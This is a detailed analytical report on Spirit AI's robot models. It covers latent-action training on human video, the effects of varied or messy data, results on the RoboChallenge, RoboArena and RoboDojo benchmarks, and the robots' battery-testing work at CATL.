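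Head cameras recorded most of the video in these studies, whereas Spirit AI relies heavily on handheld grippers. Other developers have used such grippers at scale, training *RDT2* on over 10,000 hours of recordings and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* on over 100,000. In Spirit AI's own test, its v1.8 model did much better than Xiaomi's despite having no more pre-training data. If that test was fair, something other than the number of hours caused most of the difference in performance.

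### Latent actions

The usual way to label the movements in a video is to track the person's hand and treat its path as if it were a robot's. When the person's other arm blocks the view, the software may guess a plausible but wrong path, which the robot model then learns.

A latent action avoids tracking altogether. It is a short list of numbers that a network learns to use as a description of what changed between two frames. One half of the network, the encoder, receives both frames and produces the list. The other half, the decoder, receives only the earlier frame and the list, and has to reconstruct the later frame:

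z = E(x₁, x₂), x̂₂ = D(x₁, z).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two frames, E is the encoder, z is the latent action, D is the decoder and x̂₂ is the decoder's reconstruction of x₂. Training makes x̂₂ as similar as possible to x₂. The list of numbers in z has to be short, perhaps 32 numbers, or the encoder could copy the whole second frame into it. With so little room, the most useful thing to store is the change between the frames, such as a hand moving left and closing.

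The robot model then learns to predict z from the earlier frame and the instruction, just as it would learn to predict motor commands, and no one has to decide in advance what the 32 numbers mean. It later learns to produce real commands from a much smaller set of robot recordings.

JD.com researchers Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with hand tracking in *LAPT-Scale*. They pre-trained the same robot model with three kinds of labels, then trained each version on the same 250 hours of robot data. They tested each version on three tasks, with 20 attempts per task. DreamDojo, in the middle row, is an earlier latent-action system that learned only by reconstructing pixels.

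| Labels on the human video | 0 hours | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked hand motion | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| DreamDojo latent actions | 55.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| LAPT-Scale latent actions | 55.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Training on 5,000 hours of video with hand-tracking labels worked no better than using no video. The researchers suggest that tracking errors accumulated as they added video from more sources. If so, more hours of video may not make up for noisy labels.

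But with only 60 attempts, the fall from 75 to 55 percent is a rough estimate, and the true fall could be anywhere from about 3 to 37 percentage points. Most of the fall came from one task with a cup, where success dropped from 20 out of 20 to 8 out of 20, while success with a pair of headphones rose slightly. The drop on the cup task is too large to be chance variation between attempts, but it could be a peculiarity of one training run. Repeating the training would show whether it was. The gap between the two latent-action systems at 5,000 hours is small enough to be chance.

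The comparison also slightly favored latent actions, because the LAPT-Scale network learned to describe changes from 23,300 hours of video even when the robot model itself trained on only 1,000. EgoScale's hand-tracking labels kept helping up to 20,000 hours, so such labels don't always fail. Xiang and colleagues do show convincingly that human video with good labels helped. Without that video, the success rate was 55 percent, and extra training on robot data to match the computing budget left it at 53.3 percent.

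A latent action can also describe the background instead of the hand's motion. Most of the pixels in a kitchen video show the room, so a network that only reconstructs pixels may encode more about the cupboards than about the hand. Xiang and colleagues added a penalty for getting the direction of motion wrong in each part of the picture. Without it, success on a hard simulated test dropped from 89.3 to 77.8 percent, although the reconstructed pictures were almost as accurate.

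Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *SALA* that latent actions tend to cluster by room rather than by movement. The researchers used captions to correct this, so that a person grasping a cup gets a latent action similar to that of a robot grasping a bottle. Adding human videos of the target tasks then raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 53.75 to 72.5 percent, with the same robot demonstrations.

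For Spirit AI, latent actions matter most for internet video. The company's handheld grippers record their own position, so the data they collect should avoid most of the hand-tracking errors in the JD.com experiment. Wearable and handheld equipment has this advantage whether or not the demonstrations are scripted.

### Arms, fingers and objects

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) increased the human data from about 18 hours to 1,850 while keeping the robot data fixed, and measured the error separately for different parts of a movement. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in wrist position fell by about a fifth, but the errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently improve.

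This makes sense because a tracking error of one centimeter hardly matters when an arm moves 30 centimeters, but it can be as large as a fingertip's whole movement. Humans and robots also differ more in their fingers than in how they reach. The success rate in a simulator rose by only 5 to 6 percentage points, or about 13 more successes in 240 attempts, which could be due to chance.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, reached a more optimistic result about fingers. Their team at the Chinese company GigaAI tested four real tasks, including dealing cards and picking up eggs, with 80 attempts per model. They added one kind of information at a time:

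| Human data in pre-training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Video only | 52.5% |
| Video and arm movements | 56.3% |
| Video, arm and finger movements | 65.0% |

Finger movements gave the largest gain. This seems to contradict EgoStudy, but the two teams described fingers differently. EgoStudy used fingertip positions, and GigaAI used joint angles for a robot hand. Zheng and colleagues had tried both in EgoScale and found joint angles more reliable, because a small error in a fingertip's position could produce a hand posture that makes no sense. GigaAI also had about four times as much human data. Finger recordings can probably help a robot if someone converts them well, but the evidence is thin, since adding them led to just seven more successes in 80 attempts.

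The same team increased the amount of human data from zero to 7,831 hours in four equal increments, keeping the number of training steps fixed. Success and partial progress both improved with each increment. When the team removed the robot recordings from pre-training, the model had only one fewer success in 80 attempts, although it still had robot demonstrations of each task for fine-tuning. This is good support for Spirit AI's view that robots needn't be present for most of the data collection.

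Video without any movement labels helped GigaAI very little. *Open-HumanWAM* reports a similar result in simulation. After equal training on 1,000 hours of video, a model with labels for half of it succeeded 34.8 percent of the time with new backgrounds, compared with 13.0 percent for a model with no labels. *Ego4WAM* (2026), however, reports a benefit from 15,000 hours of unlabeled video, although scores on the benchmark were still only around 10 to 14 percent. On balance, these results favor paying people to wear sensors over downloading more video.

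Even a model that predicts hands very well may not predict what they do to objects. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained world models on 300 to 30,000 hours of human video and had them generate images of what would happen next, given the person's movements. In one example, the hands folding a sheet of paper were almost exactly where they should be, but the paper had the wrong shape throughout.

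The researchers scored how well the predicted outlines of hands and objects overlapped with the real ones. A hundred times more data improved both scores, but the object score started lower and improved more slowly. When the researchers drew the person's skeleton into the model's input, the model predicted hands better with 1,000 hours of data than it had with 30,000 hours and no skeleton. The object score still leveled off far below what a useful simulator would need. Focusing the training on moving objects raised that level somewhat.

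This experiment tested video prediction, and a robot can fold paper without being able to predict how the paper will look. But the result is a warning for Spirit AI, which added a world model in v1.6 and wants its robots to handle cloth and cables. The shapes of these objects are the hardest to predict, and collecting another million hours of data may not be the cheapest way to improve results on them.

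### Dirty data as varied tasks

"Dirty" data can mean that people do many different tasks, that they do the same task in different styles, or that the recordings contain errors. The experiments had different results for each.

The case for training on varied tasks is strong. *Open-HumanWAM* provides the best test, using two 100-hour datasets built from the same collection. The narrow dataset covered 62 tasks in 222 scenes and averaged about an hour and a half of video per task. The broad one covered 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes, with an average of less than three minutes per task. The researchers also built narrow and broad datasets of 500 and 1,000 hours, and both series ended with the same 5,000-hour dataset.

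The team emphasizes that performance rose faster when variety grew along with the hours. With new backgrounds, it rose 4.7 points more for each tenfold increase in hours. But both series finish at the same point, so the steeper one must have started lower. The fitted slopes imply that the broad 100-hour dataset, which had three minutes each of a great many tasks, was about 8 points better than the narrow one, which had an hour and a half each of a few.

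AgiBot's 2025 paper *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* found that, in pre-training on robot data, the number of different tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each one. This supports Gao's argument, which AgiBot has no particular reason to favor because it is one of Spirit AI's main Chinese competitors.

In EgoStudy, training on human video from a single source gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the error of training on a similar amount from several sources. Yuan and colleagues note that the mixed data also included robot demonstrations and that the gap reflects both changes, so it can't be credited to the variety of sources alone.

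As with Spirit AI's own comparison, these results support variety, not necessarily the lack of a script.

### Dirty data as different habits

The AgiBot paper found that differences in how people do the same task can make it harder for a model to learn, and it identified speed as a major cause. For example, the camera may show a cup in the same place for two workers, but half a second later the fast worker's hand will be 15 centimeters closer to it and the slow worker's only 5. The picture doesn't indicate which speed the model should imitate.

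Flow matching can in principle represent both speeds, just as it can represent reaching around a bottle on either side. But a picture shows which side the hand is on, not how fast it is moving, so the robot may choose a new speed with every chunk of actions. When AgiBot's researchers corrected for differences in speed, performance improved by 15 percent, the gain they would have expected from 2.5 times as much pre-training data.

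That result is a problem for the strongest version of Spirit AI's argument. A thousand contractors who record themselves in their own way will work at different speeds, and by AgiBot's measure, failing to correct for that variation could waste more than half of the data's value.

Correcting it may not require consistent demonstrations, though. GigaAI created faster versions of its training data by skipping frames, and labeled each version with its speed for the model. At the triple-speed setting, this model tidied a table successfully in 90 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for an ordinary model with its movements sped up. At normal speed, both succeeded every time. Physical Intelligence's labels for quality and speed work on the same principle. A developer can keep varied recordings as long as the model receives labels that distinguish them.

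### Dirty data as faulty recordings

The teams that got good results from messy human video generally discarded much of it first. Yuan and colleagues kept about 1,850 of the roughly 18,000 hours they started with for EgoStudy. Xiang and colleagues kept 5,100 of the 13,300 hours they considered for training their robot model, removing clips with heavy blur, missing hands or long periods when nothing happened. The *Open-HumanWAM* team ended up with 50,000 of its original 104,000 hours, partly through similar filtering.

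Spirit AI, by comparison, says that 95 percent of its data passes its checks. Its contractors make recordings for this purpose with equipment the company designed, so a higher rate is to be expected. The higher rate could also mean that the checks are lenient.

Even accurate recordings can be inconsistent with each other, because different datasets may define "forward" relative to the room, the camera or the wrist. *Open-HumanWAM* reports that converting four sources to the same convention raised success with new backgrounds from 43.2 to 52.2 percent, using the same 1,000 hours of video.

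Unscripted recordings also need to be split into clips and captioned. EgoStudy's models did better when researchers cut long recordings into complete actions with a clear beginning and end, and when each clip had a detailed caption instead of two words such as "grasp cup." With a script, the company knows in advance what each clip will show. Unscripted collection moves some of the labor to after the recording, when a person or program has to work out what each clip shows.

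There is some evidence for keeping bad demonstrations. *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10 percent gain from using low-quality recordings, about 30 percent of the total, that developers would normally discard because they harm training. The model learns how scenes change as well as which actions to take, so a clumsy attempt to pick up a cup can still teach it what happens when a hand hits a cup.

The same reasoning would apply to the recordings of dropped bottles that Han wants to keep. But low-quality recordings include hesitations and failed grasps as well as accidents, and none of these experiments added or removed accidents alone. Spirit AI could test the effect of accidents by training two otherwise identical models, one with the dropped-bottle recordings and one without, and comparing how they respond when someone knocks a bottle out of the robot's hand.

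## How Spirit's models rank in public robot tests

Spirit AI's models took first place in two public tests on physical robots in 2026, RoboChallenge in January and RoboArena in June. In both tests, outsiders arranged the objects and judged the attempts, so the results don't depend on tasks Spirit AI picked or a robot it built. But both leads were small, and less than two weeks after the RoboArena result, that test's organizers reported evidence that somebody had manipulated it. In a third test, RoboDojo, the model that had won in January almost never succeeded.

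### Thirty tasks on a table

RoboChallenge is a group of ten robots that outside developers can control over the internet. Dexmal, a Chinese company, runs it with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Dexmal also develops AI models for robots, so it competes with some of the entrants.

Table30, the first RoboChallenge benchmark, has 30 tasks on or around a table (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, *RoboChallenge*, 2025). The tasks include stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth, plugging in a network cable and making a vegetarian sandwich. The benchmark uses four kinds of robot, three with one arm and one with two.

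Entrants download up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task and fine-tune their models on them. During a test, the model stays on the entrant's own computer, and the entrant's software requests camera images from the robot and sends back movements, which the robot carries out in order. The organizers therefore don't have to install each entrant's software, but they can't check what is running. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that an entrant could run a different model from the one it named, or have a person steer the robot. They rely on entrants' honesty and ask them to publish their models, which Spirit AI did with v1.5.

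Each attempt is worth up to 10 points. In the drawer task, the robot earns 2 points for reaching the drawer, 3 for turning its gripper toward the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for moving its arm back. It loses half a point for every retry. A robot that opens the drawer but leaves its arm there gets 9 points, and the attempt still counts as a success because the last stage is optional. A robot that never grips the handle can still earn 5 points, though the attempt counts as a failure. Each model gets 10 attempts per task, or 300 in all. PRM-as-a-Judge, an outside project that rescored the published videos, reports the same number of attempts.

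The person who resets the objects after each attempt can affect the result. Yakefu and colleagues had three kinds of testers run the same models on two tasks. Testers who had developed the models got better results because they learned where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the box there. Testers new to the task got unstable results. RoboChallenge now overlays a faint image of the starting scene from an earlier demonstration on the live camera view, and the tester moves the objects until the two match.

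That makes the starting positions much more consistent, but the lighting and camera angles still change over time. The organizers also proposed a fairer procedure, in which a tester prepares a scene without knowing which of several models will run. Their standard service instead tests each model separately.

### Spirit v1.5's lead over π0.5

Spirit v1.5 scored 66.09 points in January, against 61.84 for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Its lead was larger in complete successes:

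| Model | Success rate | Successes in 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit v1.5 | 50.33% | 151 |
| π0.5 | 42.67% | 128 |
| Wall-OSS | 35.33% | 106 |
| π0 | 28.33% | 85 |

Wall-OSS is an open model from Spirit AI's competitor X Square Robot.

To see how much of the lead over π0.5 could be luck, suppose that each model has a fixed chance of success and that every attempt is independent. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is then

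(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

Here p₁ is 151/300, p₂ is 128/300 and n is 300. The difference is 7.7 percentage points and the margin of error is 8.0, so the interval runs from about zero to 16 points. Spirit v1.5 was probably better, but it could have been no better. Its lead over Wall-OSS is much more certain, with an interval of about 7 to 23 points.

This calculation treats all 300 attempts as the same task, which overstates the role of luck. π0.5 succeeded every time at stacking bowls and never at making a sandwich, and repeating those tasks would probably give nearly the same results. Using π0.5's results for each task, and assuming Spirit v1.5's were about as consistent, narrows the interval to roughly 2 to 13 points, so Spirit's lead on these 30 tasks was probably real.

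There are reasons to be cautious about the narrower interval. A problem with the lighting could affect all ten attempts at a task, so the attempts aren't fully independent. Yakefu and colleagues' table of individual tasks also adds up to 131 successes for π0.5, three more than in their ranking. It is even less certain which model is better at tabletop work in general, because a different set of 30 tasks might have favored π0.5.

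A model could also average 50 percent overall with very little ability to handle cloth or cables, the kind of task Spirit AI cares about most. Across the first five entries, which didn't include Spirit's, the success rate was 42 percent for simple picking and placing but only 8 percent for the three tasks with soft materials. π0.5 folded the dishcloth in two of ten attempts and plugged in the network cable in two.

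### Thirty models or one

Table30 lets entrants fine-tune a separate model for each task. Yakefu and colleagues did this for π0.5, and training typically took a day per task on a machine with eight graphics processors. Spirit AI probably did the same, because its January release included a version of v1.5 fine-tuned for only one of the 30 tasks, moving objects into a box.

Thirty fine-tuned models can all start from the same pre-trained one, so the result is some evidence of how good a starting point v1.5 is, but it doesn't show that v1.5 can do all 30 tasks as a single model. A household robot that worked this way would have to load one model to put shoes on a rack and another to water a plant, and it would have no model for a task nobody had prepared.

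Training one model to do more tasks can lower its success rate. Student volunteers trained π0.5 on a mixture of tasks, with one model for each kind of robot and about 50 demonstrations per task. The overall success rate fell from 42.67 percent to 17.67 percent. On the shoe rack task, it fell from nine successes in ten to none, although π0.5 got better at clearing a dining table. The overall drop must be partly due to the smaller number of demonstrations, and may be partly due to the volunteers having less experience with the model.

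RoboChallenge also ranks these broader entries separately. According to *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), the rules of its generalist track allow one model per kind of robot, so four models cover all 30 tasks. By June, the Qwen model had reached a 45 percent success rate there, ahead of 37 percent for another robot model, DM0. Qwen's 135 successes were 16 fewer than Spirit v1.5 had in January, a gap small enough to be chance. Qwen's result is more impressive for anyone who wants a general robot, because it used four models where Spirit AI probably needed 30.

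### Blind comparisons at RoboArena

RoboArena comes closer to testing what people usually mean by a general robot, because nobody fixes the tasks in advance. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) first ran it at seven universities, all using the same model of Franka arm on a movable table. NVIDIA researchers helped develop it.

An evaluator asks a central server for two models, which it picks at random and doesn't name. The evaluator arranges some objects and writes an instruction, such as to put a marker in a mug. The first model tries the task, the evaluator puts everything back as closely as possible, and the second model tries it. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. The preference is useful even when the scores are equal, because one model may have moved faster or with less hesitation.

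The simplest way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every entrant a strength θ and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two equally strong entrants each have a 50 percent chance. But this formula ignores the task. If an evaluator asks for something that both robots nearly always manage, or nearly always fail at, the result tells us little about which is stronger. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort tasks into hidden groups and use

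P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τₜ)].

For each group t, ν is the share of tasks in it and τ is its difficulty. ψ adjusts for a model being unusually good or bad at one group, such as opening things. The first σ works like the chance that A does the task well, and the square brackets contain the chance that B doesn't. The formula multiplies the two and averages over the groups.

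Suppose there is only one group, and A does 80 percent of its tasks well while B does 60 percent. The chance that A does well and B doesn't is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance of the opposite is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. So A wins about 73 percent of the comparisons in which only one of them does well. An algorithm finds the strengths and difficulties that would make the recorded preferences most likely.

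To check the method, the researchers had evaluators run all seven models in their study on every task, making 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the blind pairs was closer to the ranking from this exhaustive test than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks was. About 100 comparisons in total were enough to rank the seven models well, though the ranking kept improving with more.

### First place in June

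On June 3, 2026, the same day as its 1.5 billion yuan funding round, Spirit AI announced that Spirit v1.6 had topped RoboArena. Feng (2026) reports in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* that, according to the company, no Chinese model had done this before. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* gives the scores. NVIDIA's DreamZero was third, so π0.5 finished lower.

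*Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on its own model, reprints the leaderboard from May 30, which shows how few comparisons the leading scores were based on. The uncertainty in the table is the standard deviation RoboArena gave for each score.

| Model | Score, May 30 | Uncertainty | Comparisons by May 30 | Score, June 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit v1.6 | 1,785 | 43 | 157 | 1,924 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 1,870 | 122 | 20 | 1,881 |
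| DreamZero | 1,732 | 38 | 211 | 1,763 |

Spirit v1.6 led Cosmos 3 by 43 points on RoboArena in June. Many rankings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If RoboArena's public scores do too, evaluators would prefer Spirit v1.6 in about 56 percent of comparisons with Cosmos 3.

The uncertainty in that gap was probably much larger than the gap itself. Unless Cosmos 3 received many more comparisons in those four days, its score could easily have been off by 100 points. The May uncertainties imply only about a 63 percent chance that Spirit v1.6 was really the better model. Its 161-point lead over DreamZero is much more certain, because both models had well over 100 comparisons.

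Spirit v1.6's score rose 139 points between the two dates, more than three times its stated uncertainty, while the two NVIDIA models' scores rose 11 and 31. A score can change when new comparisons come in, when other models' scores shift or when a developer updates the model on its server. It isn't clear which of these explains Spirit v1.6's rise.

Less than two weeks later, Pertsch (2026), one of RoboArena's lead developers, reported in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the organizers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" and had taken steps to protect the test. A blog post from around the same time, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, explains that some teams that had volunteered to evaluate pairs of models often didn't finish their assigned evaluations.

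Unfinished evaluations can distort a ranking if evaluators choose which ones to drop. Suppose a model would win half of its 100 comparisons, but an evaluator who favors it abandons half of the ones it is losing. Its record is then 50 wins and 25 losses. Though the model is no better, its rating rises by about 120 points on the chess scale, nearly three times the gap between Spirit v1.6 and Cosmos 3.

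RoboArena's design could tempt developers to evaluate dishonestly. A team earns one evaluation of its own model for each one it carries out, so developers have a good reason to act as evaluators. They also host their own models, and a developer watching its server might notice when its model was running, which would defeat the blinding. Atreya and colleagues warned in 2025 that they hadn't tested the system against dishonest evaluators.

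The blog post doesn't name Spirit AI or any other team as responsible. The organizers also began marking models that had few comparisons, and the post describes Spirit in mid-June as still competing for the top spot, but "with low confidence." This suggests that v1.6 was one of the best models on RoboArena that month, but that nobody could reliably say whether it was the best.

### The opposite order on RoboDojo

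RoboDojo, a benchmark that came out in July, has 42 simulated tasks and a separate test on physical robots. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports how far Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 got on the physical robots:

| Share of attempts that reached | Spirit v1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the task | 66.7% | 85.3% |
| Half of the task | 29.2% | 60.6% |
| Three quarters of the task | 7.5% | 38.8% |
| Complete success | 0% | 17.1% |

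This reverses the RoboChallenge order, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 120 attempts for Spirit v1.5 and 170 for π0.5, so the two models may not have faced exactly the same tasks, but Spirit v1.5 completed none of its attempts.

Results on the simulated tasks were similar. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.14 percent for Spirit v1.5, with no successes in three of the five categories. These tasks are clearly very hard for every model. A leaderboard from a month later in *XPolicyLab* (2026), which describes the software behind the test, lists the best model at 14.88 percent and π0.5 at 6.91 percent.

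A model that could complete half of Table30 is probably better than its simulated result suggests. One possible cause of the gap is that RoboDojo's team trained and ran the models in the simulated test, whereas Spirit AI prepared its own entry for RoboChallenge. *XPolicyLab* warns that two systems can use different color orders for images or different scales for a gripper's opening without raising an error. A robot that interprets a "half open" command as "nearly closed" will fail almost every task, however well its model was trained.

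Alternatively, v1.5 may be hard for outsiders to fine-tune well, and its RoboChallenge result may have owed a lot to the company's own experience. That would matter to a customer who planned to adapt the open model without Spirit AI's help. π0.5 has had many more outside users, which gives them more chances to find and fix mistakes of either kind. Spirit AI could distinguish between these explanations by fine-tuning v1.5 for RoboDojo itself and resubmitting it.

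### Language models take the lead

Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 evaluation sessions by July 17, up from 612 in the original study. Newer models have passed Spirit's model in at least one ranking that combines many tests, but it isn't clear exactly when that happened or who leads RoboArena or Table30 in December.

That ranking is the Robot Intelligence Index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) presents the November 23 version, in which the top two models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, general-purpose language models that control robots by writing code. Nine of the top ten models had come out in the previous three months. Spirit v1.5 came out in January and v1.6 in June, so at most one of them could still have been in the top ten. Spirit v1.8 came out after the ranking.

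Playground's index, which uses a chess rating scale, puts the odds of GPT-6.2 Astra outscoring π0 on the same benchmark at about 100 to 1. This casts doubt on the idea that a company needs a million hours of human recordings to lead in robotics. General-purpose models learn mainly from text, images and code, and their robot skills have risen faster than those of models built only for robots. Playground suspects that developers of general-purpose models have also started training them specifically to use robots, because the newest ones do better on robot tasks than their coding ability would predict.

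But language models that rank high aren't yet practical robot controllers. In one RoboDojo test, the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest physical tasks, and each finished task took about half an hour and $115 of computing. That is too slow and expensive for a robot that clears restaurant tables. Spirit AI's type of model, which produces movements directly and runs many times a minute, is still much faster. The two approaches could work together, with a language model planning the job and a smaller model moving the arm.

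### Separating the data from the model

Spirit AI presents its rankings alongside its argument for dirty data, but the rankings compare complete systems, not just training data. Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 use different vision-language models and pre-training data, and different teams fine-tuned them. Even if it were certain that Spirit v1.5 had won, it would be unclear which of these differences was responsible.

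Spirit v1.5 probably owes some of its success, and possibly much of it, to Alibaba's work on Qwen3-VL, the family of vision-language models it uses. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a very simple action head to a Qwen3-VL model and fine-tuned it without any pre-training on robot data. They report that a single model trained this way beat π0.5 by 20 percent on RoboChallenge, although they may have compared it with the weaker π0.5 entry that handled several tasks at once. In simulated tests, they also found that pre-training on a large mixture of robot data sometimes made the model worse.

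Table30 is also poorly suited to showing the benefits of varied data. Entrants get up to 1,000 demonstrations of the exact task, the kind of repeated, task-specific data Spirit AI wants to rely on less, and the tester copies the starting scene from a demonstration. In the *Open-HumanWAM* experiments, human video made a very large difference in unfamiliar scenes but almost none in scenes that matched the demonstrations. So if Spirit AI is right about dirty data, Table30 may understate the advantage.

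RoboArena is a much better test of whether Spirit's training helps in unfamiliar places, because evaluators keep changing the room, the objects and the instruction. Spirit v1.6's high position there is the best public evidence that it does. But the ranking doesn't separate the effect of the training data from that of the model's design. v1.6 added a world model, which predicts future images, and its nearest rivals, Cosmos 3 and DreamZero, also predict them. This shared design may explain the three models' scores better than their differing training data does.

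*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that π0.5 stayed near the top of several leaderboards for an unusually long time, and credits the tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot recordings it was trained on. Spirit AI takes almost the opposite position. Both explanations fit the rankings, since nobody has entered a version of π0.5 trained on dirty data or a version of Spirit v1.6 trained on clean data.

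The rankings are evidence against the objection that unscripted recordings teach robots so many bad habits that the models become useless. If that were true, Spirit AI would be unlikely to place near the top of two physical tests run by other people. Its approach is compatible with a very good model, but the rankings don't show whether a scripted dataset of the same size would have produced a better one.

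Spirit AI could answer that question with the two models it trained for its January comparison, one on scripted data and one on unscripted data. It could fine-tune both the same way and submit them to RoboArena under names that don't reveal which is which. If evaluators preferred one model 60 percent of the time, about 200 direct comparisons would usually be enough to detect the difference, slightly more than the 157 comparisons v1.6 had received by the end of May.

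## The robots at work at CATL and JD.com

Spirit AI's best-documented deployment is on a battery-pack line at CATL's plant in Luoyang, in central China. The line opened in December 2025, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that CATL was still using the robots. A robot on the line makes much the same connection all day, and each failure holds up a battery pack, whereas a robot in a public benchmark may attempt each task only ten times.

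### Plugging test cables into battery packs

Before a pack leaves the line, CATL runs two final tests on it, EOL (end of line) and DCR (direct-current resistance). An EOL test typically covers the pack's insulation and electronics. In a DCR test, a machine draws a strong current and measures how far the pack's voltage falls:

R = ΔV / ΔI.

R is the resistance, ΔV is the fall in voltage and ΔI is the change in current. If drawing 200 amperes lowers the voltage from 400 volts to 390, the resistance is 10/200, or 0.05 ohms. An unusually high result can mean a weak cell or a bad joint inside the pack.

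Someone first has to connect the pack to the test equipment. Monika reports in *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing* that workers used to do this by hand, pushing plugs that carry several hundred volts into designated points on the pack. If a plug goes in badly, current can jump across the gap and burn the worker. Spirit AI's Moz1 robot, which CATL calls Xiao Mo, took over this job. It inspects the line when it has nothing to plug in.

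CATL had left the job to people even though battery lines were already highly automated, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025). The job is hard to automate partly because the plug hangs from a soft cable that settles differently after each test. Even when a fixture holds the pack still, the plug may point left one time and down the next. Once a gripper picks up the plug, the cable pulls on it with a force that depends on where the gripper took hold. CATL also tests many kinds of pack in small batches, so an engineer who programmed a conventional robot for one model would have to redo much of the work for the next.

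Spirit AI's robot finds the plug and the socket in its camera images instead, so it can correct its aim when a pack arrives two centimeters too far left. Monika reports that the robot also adjusts how hard it pushes, so that the plug goes all the way in without damaging the cable.

It isn't clear how the robot learned to control that force. Basic handheld recordings don't capture force, so the skill probably came from somewhere else. The robot may have learned it from teleoperated demonstrations, or a conventional force controller may work alongside the VLA. The line also opened a month before Spirit AI released v1.5 and two months before the company announced 200,000 hours of data, so the line's success is weak evidence for the dirty-data strategy.

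CATL described the line as the first in the world to use humanoid robots at scale for battery packs. Caixin wrote more cautiously that CATL had begun testing them. The robots do real production work, but Gao later said that cost was limiting CATL to a few units, which fits Caixin's description better.

Still, CATL kept Spirit AI's robots for at least nine months. According to the digest, humanoid trials at carmakers, including BMW and Mercedes-Benz, usually ran for less than a month. A factory has little reason to keep a machine that repeatedly gets in the way, but CATL may be more patient than most customers because it supplies the robots' batteries and its co-founder's investment firm has put money into Spirit AI.

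### Skilled-worker speed and triple the workload

In its February funding release, Spirit AI said the robots match skilled workers' cycle times. Pandaily's *World's First* reports that their daily output is three times that of manual labor. These are different measures, and both figures come from CATL's December announcement.

ChinaEVHome's *Embodied AI Robots Achieve Scaled Deployment at CATL’s Battery Production Lines* (2025) reports CATL's claim that the robot's cycle time, the time it takes to complete one job, has reached the level of a skilled worker. The tripling refers to a whole day's work. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL* quotes CATL, in translation, as saying "the daily workload has tripled compared to manual labor."

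VnExpress's *World’s largest EV battery maker CATL rolls out humanoid robots* attributes the difference to round-the-clock work, which is consistent with a simple calculation. If a person and a robot both need 90 seconds per connection, the person makes 320 in an eight-hour shift and the robot makes 960 in 24 hours. If the robot loses two hours to charging and maintenance, it makes 880, or 2.75 times as many as the person. CATL also mentioned continuous production of several battery models, so quick changes between models may contribute too.

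CATL's claim is about how much work one robot does in a day, so it could be true even if the robot is no faster than a person. In a plant that already runs three shifts, three people make the same 960 connections. One robot could replace all three, but the line wouldn't produce any more batteries, so Pandaily's word "output" is misleading.

### Ten failures a day

Monika reports that the robot made more than 99 percent of its connections successfully during live production. At 1,000 connections a day, up to ten would fail, or about one every two and a half hours. If someone needs three minutes to walk over, reseat the plug and restart the robot, ten failures would take up half an hour a day. That is a small share of 24 hours of work, but someone has to be nearby day and night.

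CATL's figure is for individual connections, so the share of packs that need attention could be higher than the share of connections that fail. If each pack needs four connections and each works 99 percent of the time, all four work in about 96 percent of packs. The accounts of CATL's announcement don't say how many connections each pack needs.

They also don't explain whether a second attempt counts. Suppose that the robot's first attempt works 90 percent of the time, and that it can try once more after a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within two attempts is

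1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99.

A robot that succeeds on 90 percent of first attempts could then have a 99 percent connection rate. This may be fine for the factory, since a retry only takes some time. But anyone comparing the figure with results from a benchmark that allows a single attempt would think the robot was much better than it is.

Unnoticed failures are more serious. A half-seated plug may conduct well enough for the test to begin and then overheat, while an unconnected plug is easy to catch because the test equipment gets no reading. Monika reports that the robot inspects the wiring connections and flags problems, which should help, but CATL hasn't said how many bad connections the robot misses.

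CATL could measure all this far more precisely than a laboratory can. After 30 days at 1,000 connections a day, a 99 percent success rate would have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, if failures are independent. Unlike a benchmark with ten attempts per task, the records could also show whether failures increase as the gripper wears, or in the first week of a new battery model.

The published figure is much less informative. CATL released it when the line opened, so it can cover only the trial period and perhaps the first days of operation. Spirit AI repeated it two months later. A success rate for the whole of 2026, with the average hours between human interventions, would be much better evidence.

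### A factory bench and a living room

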